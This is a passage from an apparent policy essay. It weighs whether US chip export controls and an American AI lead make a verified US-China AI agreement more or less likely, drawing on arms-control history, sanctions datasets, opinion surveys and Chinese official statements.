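On either reading, the monopoly didn't produce an agreement. McGuire's claim that a country won't accept limits while it expects to catch up fits the case well, better than his remedy does. The United States had a total lead and was guarding its secrets, yet Stalin still had good reason to think he could wait.

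### The missiles NATO deployed and then traded away

In the 1970s the Soviet Union began to aim the SS-20, a new missile with several warheads, at western Europe. NATO answered in 1979 with its "dual-track" decision to deploy American medium-range missiles while offering negotiations. According to Brookings (2016), the deployment was meant to provide leverage to reduce the Soviet missiles and, if that failed, to fill a perceived gap in NATO's defences. Talks began in late 1981 while preparations for the deployment continued.

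For years the policy mainly produced anger. According to the National Security Archive's *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision*, the decision worsened relations, and some people in Moscow saw it as the "last drop" that left them nothing to lose by invading Afghanistan. President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks that November, when the American missiles began to arrive.

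In December 1987, Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, under a system of checks that Kieninger says nobody had imagined before. The treaty set a verified limit, and supporters of negotiating from strength can fairly claim it as their best case, because NATO would have had much less to trade for the SS-20s without missiles of its own in Europe.

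The main rival explanation is Gorbachev. NATO's missiles had been in Europe for more than a year when he came to power, and the talks had been deadlocked. A different Soviet leader might have answered the same pressure with more missiles. Declassified records in the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) show that most of the boldest ideas of 1987, including deeper cuts and more intrusive inspections, came from the Soviet side. Greiner goes further in *The INF Treaty in Perspective*, arguing that the missiles would never have left Europe if the two leaders hadn't come to trust each other.

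In *It's Only Easy in Retrospect*, Granieri warns against reading a plan into these events. Few people predicted the outcome, and the deployment helped to end détente before it helped to produce a treaty. NATO governments also hadn't settled what they wanted. They declared the new missiles necessary but were unwilling to rule out trading them all away, a paradox that *The zero option and NATO's dual-track decision* examines. The deployment and Gorbachev may both have been necessary for the treaty, but we can't determine from one case how much each contributed.

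Even if the deployment deserves most of the credit, it supports a different policy from the one McGuire and Amodei want. NATO was willing to negotiate over the missiles from the start and eventually gave them up. McGuire would refuse to discuss the chip controls at all. Easing the controls in exchange for safety commitments, while the controls were still hurting China, would be closer to what NATO did.

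Throughout these talks, the West was also denying technology to the Soviet Union through COCOM, a committee of Western governments that listed goods members could not sell to the Eastern bloc without a licence. The United States and Japan negotiated an additional plan for supercomputers in 1984 (Johnston 1998, *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*). These controls may have contributed to a large technology gap. A joint American and Russian study found in 1991 that Russian manufacturers could not yet match the 386 processor, which was by then in ordinary American desktop computers.

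The United States and the Soviet Union eliminated a class of nuclear weapon under inspection while the United States was refusing to sell the Soviets advanced computers. Of these cases, this is the clearest evidence that two countries can keep a verified limit while one denies the other technology. But the treaty limited missiles, not the computers that the West was withholding, whereas a cap on compute would apply to the chips that export controls restrict.

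### Sanctions that Washington could lift

In 2012 the United States and the European Union imposed sanctions to cut Iran's oil income and shut it out of international banking. In a December 2013 statement that Jadaliyya quotes, President Obama said that sanctions had "crippled Iran's economy" and had brought the more moderate Hassan Rouhani to power. In July 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief.

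Iran agreed to new talks in January 2012, nearly two weeks before the EU adopted its sanctions, according to The National Interest's *5 Lessons from Getting Iran to the Table*. Iran agreed after the Americans and Europeans had stopped insisting that it suspend all uranium enrichment before any meeting. Iranian officials have said that secret contacts with Washington began even earlier, in 2011, according to statements collected by MEMRI, a translation service that strongly opposes the nuclear deal.

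Iran also moved closer to a bomb under the sanctions. In January 2012 the US defence secretary estimated that it would need 12 months to get one. A year later the figure was 8 to 12 weeks, according to NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group that supported the agreement. Both sides therefore had a reason to hurry, since Iran was losing money and Obama was running out of alternatives to war.

In spring 2013, six powers (the five permanent members of the Security Council and Germany) offered Iran modest sanctions relief on trade in gold, metals and petrochemicals. Iran offered to stop enriching uranium to 20%, but only if the others recognised its right to enrich and lifted some banking sanctions. Neither side accepted the other's offer, according to MERIP's *Learning from the Past in the Iranian Nuclear Dispute* (2014). An earlier secret meeting in Oman had failed over the same question of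 enrichment, according to a book extract in ThePrint. The United States then offered, for the first time, to accept some enrichment in exchange for unprecedented limits.

LSE's *The Iran nuclear deal* (2015) questions how effective the sanctions were, since Washington had to give way on enrichment, and gives more weight to politics inside Iran. Rouhani's election in 2013 meant hardliners no longer controlled every important institution, and the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, later backed the deal largely for domestic reasons. Obama would reply that voters chose Rouhani because of the sanctions, so the two explanations overlap. Historians can't yet settle the matter because most of the relevant records in Washington and Tehran are still secret. Accounts of these talks come mainly from people who took part in them or had a side in the argument.

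The sanctions did give Washington something to trade, but it reached an agreement only after it agreed to trade them and dropped a demand that Iran kept refusing. The United States accepted no cap on any programme of its own, so the deal is a better model for Aschenbrenner's settlement than for a limit that binds both sides.

The Iran nuclear deal also gives other countries reason to doubt American promises. President Trump scrapped the deal (The Washington Times, 2025) and restored the sanctions. China was one of the six powers that had negotiated it, so Chinese diplomats saw at first hand how easily a new president could withdraw concessions made by an earlier one.

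### The Russian requests for supercomputers

A country that can't explode nuclear weapons has to find another way to check that its old ones still work, and the main substitute is to simulate the explosions on a computer. When the major powers negotiated a complete ban on nuclear tests in the 1990s, the United States was far better placed to do this than Russia. In 1996 President Clinton announced a supercomputer that would be "300 times more powerful than any in the world". He said that it would bring a test ban closer, because the United States could look after its weapons without tests. (Clinton (1996), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, compared it to a pole vaulter who beats the world record by 600 storeys.)

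Russia had nothing similar. *Nuclear Weapons* (Johnson 1996), testimony for the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, estimated that Russian weapons laboratories were unlikely to have a computer above 3,500 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). US export rules used MTOPS much as they use TPP today. They required a licence to export computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military users in Russia and above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian users there. The test ban would therefore hurt Russia more than the United States, partly because of American export controls.

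In the talks on a nuclear test ban, the United States had wanted to allow experiments with yields equivalent to up to four pounds of explosive, while Russia had proposed up to ten tons. Other governments complained that the four-pound limit would give the Americans a unilateral advantage. In a letter to President Yeltsin in August 1995, Clinton wrote that he disagreed but would take the complaint into account, and he proposed banning any nuclear yield. He also said he wanted more cooperation between the two countries' laboratories. The letter is among the declassified papers in the Clinton Presidential Library's *CTB, October-December 1995* (2026).

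The same papers contain the White House's draft ground rules for that cooperation, dated 13 October 1995. Talks could start at once, but cooperation would begin only after the treaty was signed. Everything had to be unclassified, and nothing could help Russia design weapons or improve their performance. A separate list for the Russian side covered subjects such as lasers, the safety of stored weapons, the ageing of materials and ways to monitor the ban. It offered no computers. The United States thus did have a policy of offering help in return for a signature, although the help in the drafts was scientific work.

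That autumn two American manufacturers applied for licences to sell computers to Russian weapons laboratories, reportedly for modelling pollution. In the summer of 1996 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, asked for a much more powerful machine and said openly that it was for maintaining nuclear weapons. Johnson later gave a lower figure for its speed than in his first testimony, but by either figure it was at least six times as fast as anything the laboratories probably had. Russia signed the test ban on 24 September while these requests were still unanswered, and in October the US Commerce Department turned the manufacturers down.

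Russian officials were furious. One said Washington had pledged two supercomputers in return for Russia's signature, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russians Cry "Foul" After Ban on Computer Sales*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Seek Compromise Over Disputed Computers* gives a milder version of the claim, in which American negotiators had only hinted at such a deal. The Clinton administration denied making any such offer. The drafts support the administration, but they can't show what anyone said in private. They also show how a misunderstanding could have arisen, because the proposed joint statement mentioned cooperation to keep nuclear stockpiles safe under the test ban, and a Russian weapons scientist might well have thought this meant computers.

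Russia obtained American computers despite the denial, and its atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced in January 1997 that his laboratories had five. *U.S. Investigating Computer Exports To Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs* (Diamond, 1997) describes how they got them. Silicon Graphics shipped four without a licence in September 1996, the month Russia signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, after the buyer said they were for modelling water pollution. An IBM machine rated at 10,000 MTOPS, well above even the civilian limit, came through a European middleman. IBM eventually pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $8.67 million, and Russia moved the IBM computers to a civilian centre (Arms Control Association, *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center*).

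The refusal doesn't seem to have cost the United States the treaty. A month after Mikhailov's announcement, the two governments agreed on three joint scientific projects. A source in the Russian parliament warned that it might not ratify the ban without the computers, the Jamestown Foundation reported, but Russia did ratify it in 2000. The United States never has, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Orders Preparations for Possible Nuclear Tests in Response to Trump* (2025), so the country with the best substitute for testing was the one that held back. (Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify.)

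Russia also had reasons to sign the test ban that had nothing to do with computers. It hadn't tested a nuclear weapon since 1990, and in May 1995 it had joined almost every other country in extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely and committing to finish the test ban by 1996. Mikhailov's ministry badly wanted supercomputers, but that doesn't mean the Russian government made them a condition of signing.

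The episode is an incomplete test of a chips-for-safety trade, because the United States never agreed to supply the chips. It does show some of the practical difficulties. Officials from American laboratories told Johnson that some civilian programs look much like nuclear weapons programs, so inspectors would need experience of weapons work to tell what a computer was doing. The scandal also reduced Clinton's freedom to negotiate. In November 1997 Congress required a review by five officials before any sale of a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to countries such as Russia and China, and 180 days' notice before a president could change that threshold. According to Johnston, Clinton's national security adviser had called this an "unacceptable limit" on the president's authority over foreign policy. Clinton signed the measure anyway because it was part of a large defence bill.

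### How far the cases apply to AI

In four of these five cases, governments signed an agreement while one of them was ahead or was denying the other something it wanted. A lead or technology denial therefore does not make agreement impossible, but the cases provide very little evidence about whether either makes it more or less likely. Four out of five is not a success rate, because people remember these talks for producing a treaty or failing dramatically. If a weaker state decided that talks with a stronger one were pointless and never turned up, there was no conference for historians to study.

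The stronger side reached agreements after both conciliatory and harsh public language. Hughes spoke of stopping preparations for war, while Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and Obama spoke of Iran's crippled economy. Baruch's plan failed even though he called it "the last, best hope of earth". Reagan's example suggests that a government can still reach an agreement after harsh words if it later offers something the other side wants.

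The stronger side's concessions look more important. Hughes offered to give up ships and bases, NATO offered to give up its missiles, Obama offered sanctions relief and some enrichment, and Clinton offered to give up his four-pound experiments. Truman and Baruch refused to compromise and got no agreement. This agrees with the bargaining example, in which a lead helps only if the stronger side shares enough of the gain. But the pattern rests on only five cases, and the causation could run the other way. The stronger side may make concessions when it can already see that the other side is ready to deal, and Stalin probably wasn't.

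AI differs from these weapons in ways that mostly make agreement harder. A battleship takes years to build in a shipyard everyone knows about, and an inspector can watch a missile being destroyed. Nobody can count AI capability that way, because a better training method can improve a model without any new chips. Chips are easier to count, so a cap on compute would resemble the old treaties more than a cap on capability would. But after the naval powers limited battleships, they competed in cruisers and submarines, and AI companies could similarly put more effort into algorithms. Measures of computing power also become outdated quickly, and buyers can get around limits based on them. In the 1990s, Chinese buyers avoided the 2,000 MTOPS threshold by ordering machines rated at about 1,900 and adding processors later.

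Giving up battleships or medium-range missiles also saved money. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the Baruch Plan's lessons for AI, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note that many early proposals for atomic control began with the dual nature of nuclear energy, as a weapon and a source of power. In 1946, nuclear power was still mostly a hope. AI already earns companies a great deal of money, so a limit on it would have powerful opponents in both countries from the start.

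The timescales also differ. NATO needed eight years to get from its dual-track decision to a treaty, and it had to wait for a new Soviet leader. Pressuring the other side until it changes its mind could work in principle but take far longer than the eight-month lead McGuire estimates.

The two cases most relevant to a cap on compute are those in which the United States withheld the technology that made the proposed treaty unequal. In 1946 it withheld atomic bomb technology, and the talks failed. In 1996 it withheld supercomputers, but Russia still signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. That treaty did not limit computers, and Russia's weapons laboratories soon bought American ones by deception.

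## Statistical studies of sanctions and survey experiments on rivalry

A few famous arms talks can't show how often pressure works, so political scientists who study sanctions have collected every case they can find, including hundreds of little-known ones. These cases test the defenders' assumption that a country can win concessions by withholding something its rival wants, though none involves an AI agreement.

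### How often sanctions succeed

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott compiled the best-known collection of sanctions cases, which covers 115 cases from 1914 to 1990. They counted 40 of these, about a third, as successes. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the country imposing sanctions got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They called a case a success if the product of the two scores was at least 9. A partial victory to which sanctions made a "modest" contribution therefore counts (3 × 3), but a complete victory to which they made a minor contribution doesn't (4 × 2).

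In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, the political scientist Pape (1997) reviewed the 40 successes and accepted only five. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of what was demanded after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and nothing else explained the concession better. By his count, force had settled 18 of the cases. In 1948, for example, India imposed sanctions on the state of Hyderabad but also conquered it in four days. In another eight cases the target made no meaningful concession, six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were too unclear to judge.

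Some of Pape's own judgements are open to question. The original study credited American economic pressure with making Britain and France back down over the Suez Canal in 1956, while Pape credits a Soviet threat of nuclear attack. Elliott disputed his recount but did not persuade him, and he titled his side of the exchange *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

Pape and the original researchers mostly agreed about what had happened but disagreed about what had caused it. The same dispute would arise over any AI agreement that Beijing signed while the chip controls were in force. Defenders of the controls would credit them for the agreement, and critics would say Beijing had its own reasons to sign.

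Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) later extended the collection to 174 cases in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. A separate dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES), has 1,412 cases and includes threats that governments never carried out. In *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014) give several success rates for the TIES cases, depending on what counts as success and whether cases with no known outcome count as failures.

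| Who counted | Cases | What counts as success | Successes | Share of all cases | Share of cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott | 115 | The two scores multiply to 9 or more | 40 | About a third | – |
| Pape | The same 115 | The target concedes and nothing else explains it better | 5 | 4% | – |
| Morgan and colleagues | 1,412 | The target gives in, wholly or partly | 384 | 27% | 37.5% |
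| Morgan and colleagues | 1,412 | The sender does better than the target | 454 | 32% | 44% |
| Morgan and colleagues | 1,412 | The target gives in or the two sides settle | 576 | 41% | 56% |

*When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the academic consensus on the success rate of sanctions at about 40%. But estimates range from 4% to 56%, so someone could cite almost any figure in that range as the success rate for pressure on China. The highest figure includes settlements in which the country imposing sanctions also made concessions. A mutual AI agreement would probably be such a settlement, so this definition of success is the most relevant, but it is also the least useful for judging whether pressure produced the result.

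The typical case in TIES is also very different from the chip controls. Nearly half the cases are purely about trade. The United States was the main sender in 48% of cases, and the most frequent targets across all cases include its friends Japan, South Korea and the European Union. China was the target in about 45 cases, or 3.2%. Half of all cases ended within a year and three quarters within 2.7 years, whereas the chip controls have lasted more than four years.

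In TIES, sanctions by several countries also succeeded more often than sanctions by a single country, 51% of the time against 31% under the strictest definition. This doesn't prove that allies make sanctions work, because countries may find it easier to recruit partners when their demand is reasonable or the target is weak.

### Threats and imposed sanctions

A government that is going to back down has good reason to do so before sanctions cause any damage, so the sanctions that take effect fall mostly on governments that have already decided to hold out. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argued that most successes should come from threats for this reason, and his statistical analysis of economic and regulatory disputes supported him. Morgan (2025), in *Sanction threats*, also considers sanctions much more useful at the threat stage.

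The TIES figures are less clear. Under the broadest definition of success, senders succeeded in 262 of the 567 cases in which they only threatened sanctions (about 46%), compared with 314 of the 845 cases in which they imposed them (37%). But this comparison overstates how often threats succeed, because when a threat failed and the sender carried it out, the case is counted as an imposed sanction, not as a failed threat.

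Washington can no longer threaten to introduce the main chip controls, because it introduced them in 2022. It could still threaten a further restriction and offer to drop it in return for a specific commitment on AI safety. That would be more like the successful threats in these studies than the remote-access rule is, because BIS didn't make that rule conditional on Beijing's actions on AI safety. For the threat to work, Beijing would also have to believe that Washington would drop the restriction if China complied.

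### Why rivals concede less

Drezner's earlier work is less encouraging about pressuring China. Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, found that governments are most willing to sanction countries they expect frequent conflict with, and that those countries concede least. A country that gives in to a rival loses what it concedes and may face more pressure later, because the rival has learned that pressure works.

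Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chip controls do China 10 units of harm and that the commitment Washington wants would do it 6. If China expected no more disputes with the United States, it would make the commitment. If it thought that giving in would also do it 5 units of harm in later disputes, the total would be 11, and it would put up with the controls.

*Statistical tests* in Drezner (1999) uses evidence from the Hufbauer collection, so it depends on the same disputed judgements about what counts as success. Drezner acknowledges criticism of the data, and the researchers who collected them admit they probably missed many sanctions between smaller powers and some that major powers imposed in secret. The finding is plausible, but it would be unwise to quantify how much less China will concede.

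This finding supports critics of the chip controls only if the controls make China expect more conflict. They might well do so, but Drezner's result concerns only the effects of such expectations, and the older rivalry between the two countries could have produced them.

The finding is also about concessions, and a mutual limit isn't quite a concession. If both countries capped their compute, the United States would be giving something up too, so China would not have to look as though it had given in. Nearly all important arms control treaties are between rivals, since friends have little need of them. Drezner's work therefore counts more against McGuire's "maximum pressure", in which Washington hopes Beijing will eventually accept its terms, than against an exchange in which both sides give up something of similar value.

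China's size makes it even harder to pressure. In his slides for a January 2026 talk, *What We Know and Don't Know About Economic Sanctions*, Drezner (2026) describes great powers as the countries most able and willing to resist sanctions, and warns that they may respond with sanctions of their own. As one example of the risks, he cites Japan, which attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, only months after an American oil embargo. That case is extreme, but it is the danger Aschenbrenner had in mind when he wrote about "last-ditch military attempts".

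### Why chip controls differ from sanctions

All these success rates are for sanctions meant to change another government's behaviour, whereas the chip controls have mostly been meant to stop China from getting the chips.

Pape separates several kinds of economic pressure. In his examples, the United States is using a sanction if it threatens to punish China economically over human rights, because it wants a political concession. If it makes the same threat over copyright, it is fighting a trade war, because it wants better commercial terms. A "strategic embargo" withholds particular goods to prevent or delay improvements in a rival's military. Pape leaves such embargoes out of his count because they aren't conditional, so the target can't end them by doing what the sender asks.

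The chip controls look most like a strategic embargo. Morgan and colleagues count export controls as sanctions only when the sender wants the target to change its policies, so the chip controls would belong in their dataset only if Washington attached a demand to them.

A policy can succeed as an embargo but fail as a sanction. Pape thinks the British blockade in the First World War helped defeat Germany by weakening its military, but didn't produce popular pressure on the German government, which surrendered only when its military position was hopeless. Similarly, the chip controls could widen the American lead without making China more willing to sign an agreement.

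The original sanctions study included ten attempts to weaken a rival's military. Only two succeeded, the Allied efforts against Germany in the First World War and against Germany and Japan in the Second. Pape reclassified both as victories by force, so the category closest to the chip controls contains no success that he would credit to economic pressure alone.

Denial might still lead to an agreement in another way. Pape notes that economic warfare can sometimes coerce a country by weakening its military enough to convince it that it can't achieve its goals. McGuire similarly argues that China will negotiate once it stops believing it can catch up. But we can't tell from Pape's and Hufbauer's figures how often this works, because it depends on the target losing hope of winning, not on the economic pain becoming too great.

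Drezner draws the same distinction in his slides. A government that wants to win a concession should make a clear demand and do as much economic damage as it can. One that wants to deny a rival a technology makes no demand, keeps the costs low enough to bear for years, and needs other countries to cooperate. He thinks denial is rarely possible because targets find substitutes or buy from smugglers, though he makes a partial exception for advanced military goods with only one supplier.

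A chips-for-safety trade would turn an embargo into a sanction, because China could end it by making a commitment. The two purposes call for different policies. The United States has to be willing to lift the controls if it most wants an AI agreement, but it shouldn't want to lift them, even if Beijing agrees to everything, if it most wants to keep advanced chips out of China. Drezner lists having too many purposes and being unable to lift sanctions as old problems of American sanctions policy.

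### Experiments with Chinese respondents

The critics' case also depends on how people react to race rhetoric and chip controls. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, writes that talk of an AI race is changing how the public in both countries sees the relationship. Researchers could test this by giving some Chinese respondents an American speech about winning the AI race, others a report on the chip controls, and a third group an unrelated text, then asking everyone whether China should join a particular AI agreement. If they assigned the texts at random and the groups were large enough, they could attribute a clear difference in the answers to what people had read.

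Nobody appears to have published that experiment, but two studies have come close. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) reports three survey experiments in China, which found that US protectionism reduced Chinese citizens' support for trade. Parallel experiments on technology cooperation had the same result. Respondents wanted to retaliate against the United States, but they also became less favourable to trade in general.

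This is the best experimental evidence for the critics' claim that American restrictions turn Chinese people against cooperation. But it concerns technology cooperation, which is different from an agreement to limit a dangerous technology. Someone angry about American restrictions might want to stop working with American companies and still want a cap on American AI. They might also want an incident channel because they distrust the United States.

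*US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China* is more directly about AI. The researchers randomly reminded Chinese internet users of either competition with the United States in AI or American sanctions on Chinese technology companies, then measured how willing they were to share personal data with private companies, local government and the central government. The reminders made people more willing to share data with private companies, and the researchers think nationalism was the likely reason.

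The study didn't cover agreements, but it shows a small version of the security dilemma. News reminders of American competition or sanctions made Chinese citizens more willing to help Chinese companies, which can use personal data to improve their products. One reminder was only about competition, which suggests that rhetoric can do harm even without a new restriction.

Both studies probably understate the total effect of US policy. Chinese respondents have heard about American restrictions for years, so even those who got no reminder had already formed opinions about them. The experiments measure only the effect of one more reminder. If most of the damage has already been done, as some supporters of the controls believe, that effect could be small even if the controls have done a great deal of harm.

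### Experiments with American respondents

The best-known American experiment appears in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in 2019. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe randomly gave Americans different short messages about AI and rivalry with China, then asked how strongly they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and that it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race.

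Most of the messages had little effect, but one about the risks of an arms race reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%. People who read it were also more likely to see investment and cooperation as incompatible. The other participants agreed with investment and cooperation to a similar degree, which suggests that many Americans saw no conflict between them. Amodei takes a similar view of chip controls and safety talks. Beijing may not see them as compatible, even if Americans do.

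There is little newer work on this question. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes an experiment with 42 people from a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI. About half first imagined being a US president who learns that China has made an AI breakthrough. All 42 then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries. The scenario may have raised those estimates, which would be the opposite of what critics of race rhetoric expect.

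With only about 21 people in each group, though, an experiment is likely to detect a difference only if it is very large (roughly 0.9 standard deviations, by the usual calculation). The participants were also unusually familiar with AI risk, and they predicted what governments would do, not what they themselves would support. A person might think a crisis makes cooperation more likely and still oppose cooperating.

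### What Americans say about leading and cooperating

Ordinary opinion polls can't show what causes an attitude, but they can show how much room public opinion leaves American politicians. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults by Pew Research Center (2026), 43% called it extremely or very important that the United States is the world's leader in developing AI, and 22% called it not too important or not at all important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports more enthusiasm. RAND asked people to rate the importance of leadership from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). The surveys used different scales, so the difference may come largely from the wording.

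Americans also seem fairly open to working with China. Committee of 100's *Americans favor cooperation with China despite Washington's tough approach* (2026) reports that most people in both parties prefer engagement to confrontation, and that only 23% would ban Chinese researchers from American institutions. The Committee, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, favours better relations, so its interpretation needs some caution. But a May 2026 poll by American Compass, a conservative group that wants the two economies to separate, found that even the respondents it classed as "China Hawks" preferred closer economic cooperation to further separation, by 55% to 24%.

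These numbers weaken the argument that race rhetoric has trapped American politicians, because many voters don't think AI leadership is very important and many want to get along with China. An exchange involving chips would be harder to defend to voters, since American Compass also found that most Americans are sceptical about sharing technology with China. None of these polls included a question about a binding limit on AI, and people often support cooperation in general more than its specific terms.

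### What Chinese people say about chip restrictions

China Pulse's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* (March 2026) reported which responses to American pressure the Chinese public preferred. As a response to US sanctions on chip exports, restricting exports of rare earths (metals needed for magnets and electronics, whose supply China dominates) was more popular than investing in China's own chip industry. More people therefore preferred to hurt the United States than to make China less dependent on it. Majorities also supported several other kinds of trade retaliation.

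The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026) probably describes the same survey. It reports a sample of 2,506 adults in mainland China, representative by age, gender and region, who answered between late October and early January. It quotes the report's conclusion that the Chinese public is "ready to deal but not back down".

That combination fits the critics' argument about traps better than the idea that China will refuse any agreement. People who expect to be treated as equals might accept a limit that applied equally to both countries but reject one that kept China behind. The survey was about trade, though, so this is a guess about how they would see AI. The preference for rare earth restrictions also shows that chip controls can hinder an AI agreement for reasons unrelated to trust, because retaliation can give the two governments another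 dispute to settle before they get to AI.

Researchers could ask about AI agreements directly. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, the United States and Taiwan, about their support for different military uses of AI for *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026). A similar survey could ask people in China and the United States whether they would accept the same cap on compute, and randomly vary whether the question mentioned the chip controls.

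### How much public opinion matters in Beijing

The Chinese government doesn't need to win elections, so a change in public opinion affects its diplomacy only indirectly. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* notes that Beijing often describes popular nationalism as a limit on its freedom to compromise, even though the Communist Party has great power over public opinion. Beijing has a motive to exaggerate this limit, because a negotiator who can say that the public at home would never accept a concession can refuse it more easily.

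Gueorguiev's *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion* points to restrictions on polling, internet censorship, and doubts about how much opinion influences policy in an authoritarian state. Respondents may also give answers they consider safe. Random assignment helps with this if all groups are equally cautious. It helps less if a reminder of American sanctions makes respondents feel more pressure to answer patriotically, because the experiment would then measure what people are willing to say as well as what they think.

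Events in 2026 also suggest that public anger doesn't stop the Chinese government from talking. China Pulse reported strong public support for retaliation in March, before Beijing agreed to either the AI talks or the incident channel. Public anger would be a bigger obstacle to a verified limit, because the government would have to explain to its public why foreigners were checking Chinese data centres while the United States still refused to sell China its best chips.

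## What Chinese officials and scholars say

Chinese officials will decide whether China accepts limits on AI, and they have complained for years that the United States wants to hold their country back. In October 2022, the month BIS introduced the chip controls, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that China had faced foreign blackmail, containment and blockades over the previous five years. He also called for greater self-reliance in science and technology. Xi was describing five years and the controls were only a few days old, so some of Beijing's suspicion must predate them, although earlier American restrictions, such as those on the telecoms company Huawei, probably contributed to it.

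### The official position

China's official position is that every country should share AI. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, opposes technological monopolies and unilateral measures that disrupt AI supply chains. In September 2024, at a UN event it held with Zambia, China announced a plan to help other countries build AI capacity (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *【双语】外交部例行记者会 / MFA Regular Press Conference (2024年9月26日)*, 2024). Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said in June 2026 that AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries and should not become an arena of confrontation (Xinhua, *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*, 2026).

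These statements are too general to show which American policy bothers Beijing most. Officials are more specific when they answer accusations, but those accusations are often not about chips. Two disputes in 2026 would remain even if Washington lifted every chip control. In April another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, responded to American claims about the intellectual property of AI laboratories by urging Washington to stop "technological coercion", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). In September American security agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models, and the commerce ministry replied that the United States was pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026).

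The doctrine also complicates a verified limit on AI, for a reason that has little to do with American behaviour. China tells developing countries that AI belongs to everyone, so it would have to explain to them why it had agreed with the United States alone on how far AI should go.

Chinese leaders also treat AI safety as a real concern, not merely an American pretext. Xi devoted one of the four main parts of a July 2026 speech in Shanghai to safety and urged countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control", as Xiao (2026) recounts in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. The head of the Ministry of State Security has also called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI risks.

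### The reply to calls for a slowdown

Amodei published his call for a slowdown, along with his request for strict chip controls, on Saturday 12 September 2026. When a reporter asked Guo about it on Monday, he replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's English version, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

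Guo did not say how fast AI should develop, so this may not be a rejection of the slowdown, although it looks like one. Chinese media also give different versions of the reporter's question. Xinhua, the state news agency, mentions only the calls to slow down. Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* also includes Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatens American national security. Yicai's *外交部：散播各种威胁叙事 只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026), which draws on the state broadcaster, mentions only American companies calling Chinese AI a threat. Guo's Chinese phrase means something like "spreading various threat narratives", which fits a complaint about how China is portrayed, whereas "fear-mongering" sounds more like a dismissal of warnings about AI itself.

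The next day a reporter asked Guo to elaborate. According to *外交部：人工智能发展和治理需要践行真正的多边主义* (邵 and 吴, 2026), he said that the faster AI advances, the more quickly people need to improve safeguards against a loss of control. He noted that Chinese authorities had issued a new version of their AI safety framework the day before. But he said a few countries or companies could not solve the problem effectively on their own, and that the United Nations should be the main channel. He still didn't say whether China would consider slowing down.

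The commerce ministry was harsher, calling Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", Stan reports. The ministry responded as if Amodei spoke for the US government.

Global Times, a tabloid owned by the Communist Party's main newspaper, has stated most clearly the fear that critics of the lead strategy describe. According to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026), its editorial accused Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, of wanting to "strangle" Chinese AI to widen the gap, and only then negotiate a slowdown with Beijing. The editors objected to his proposals to withhold chips and chipmaking machines, act against distillation, and protect model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) from theft. The last objection is hard to take seriously, since Chinese companies also try to protect their weights. The editors also argued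 that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*.

This episode is weak evidence against the view that American restraint alone would bring China to accept limits. The heads of leading American AI companies called for restraint, and Guo had two chances to respond but didn't offer to match it. But Amodei also wanted to keep chips from China, and Trump had already refused to slow down, so China had no American restraint to match. A better test of the view would be for Washington to offer to slow American companies without placing new restrictions on Chinese ones.

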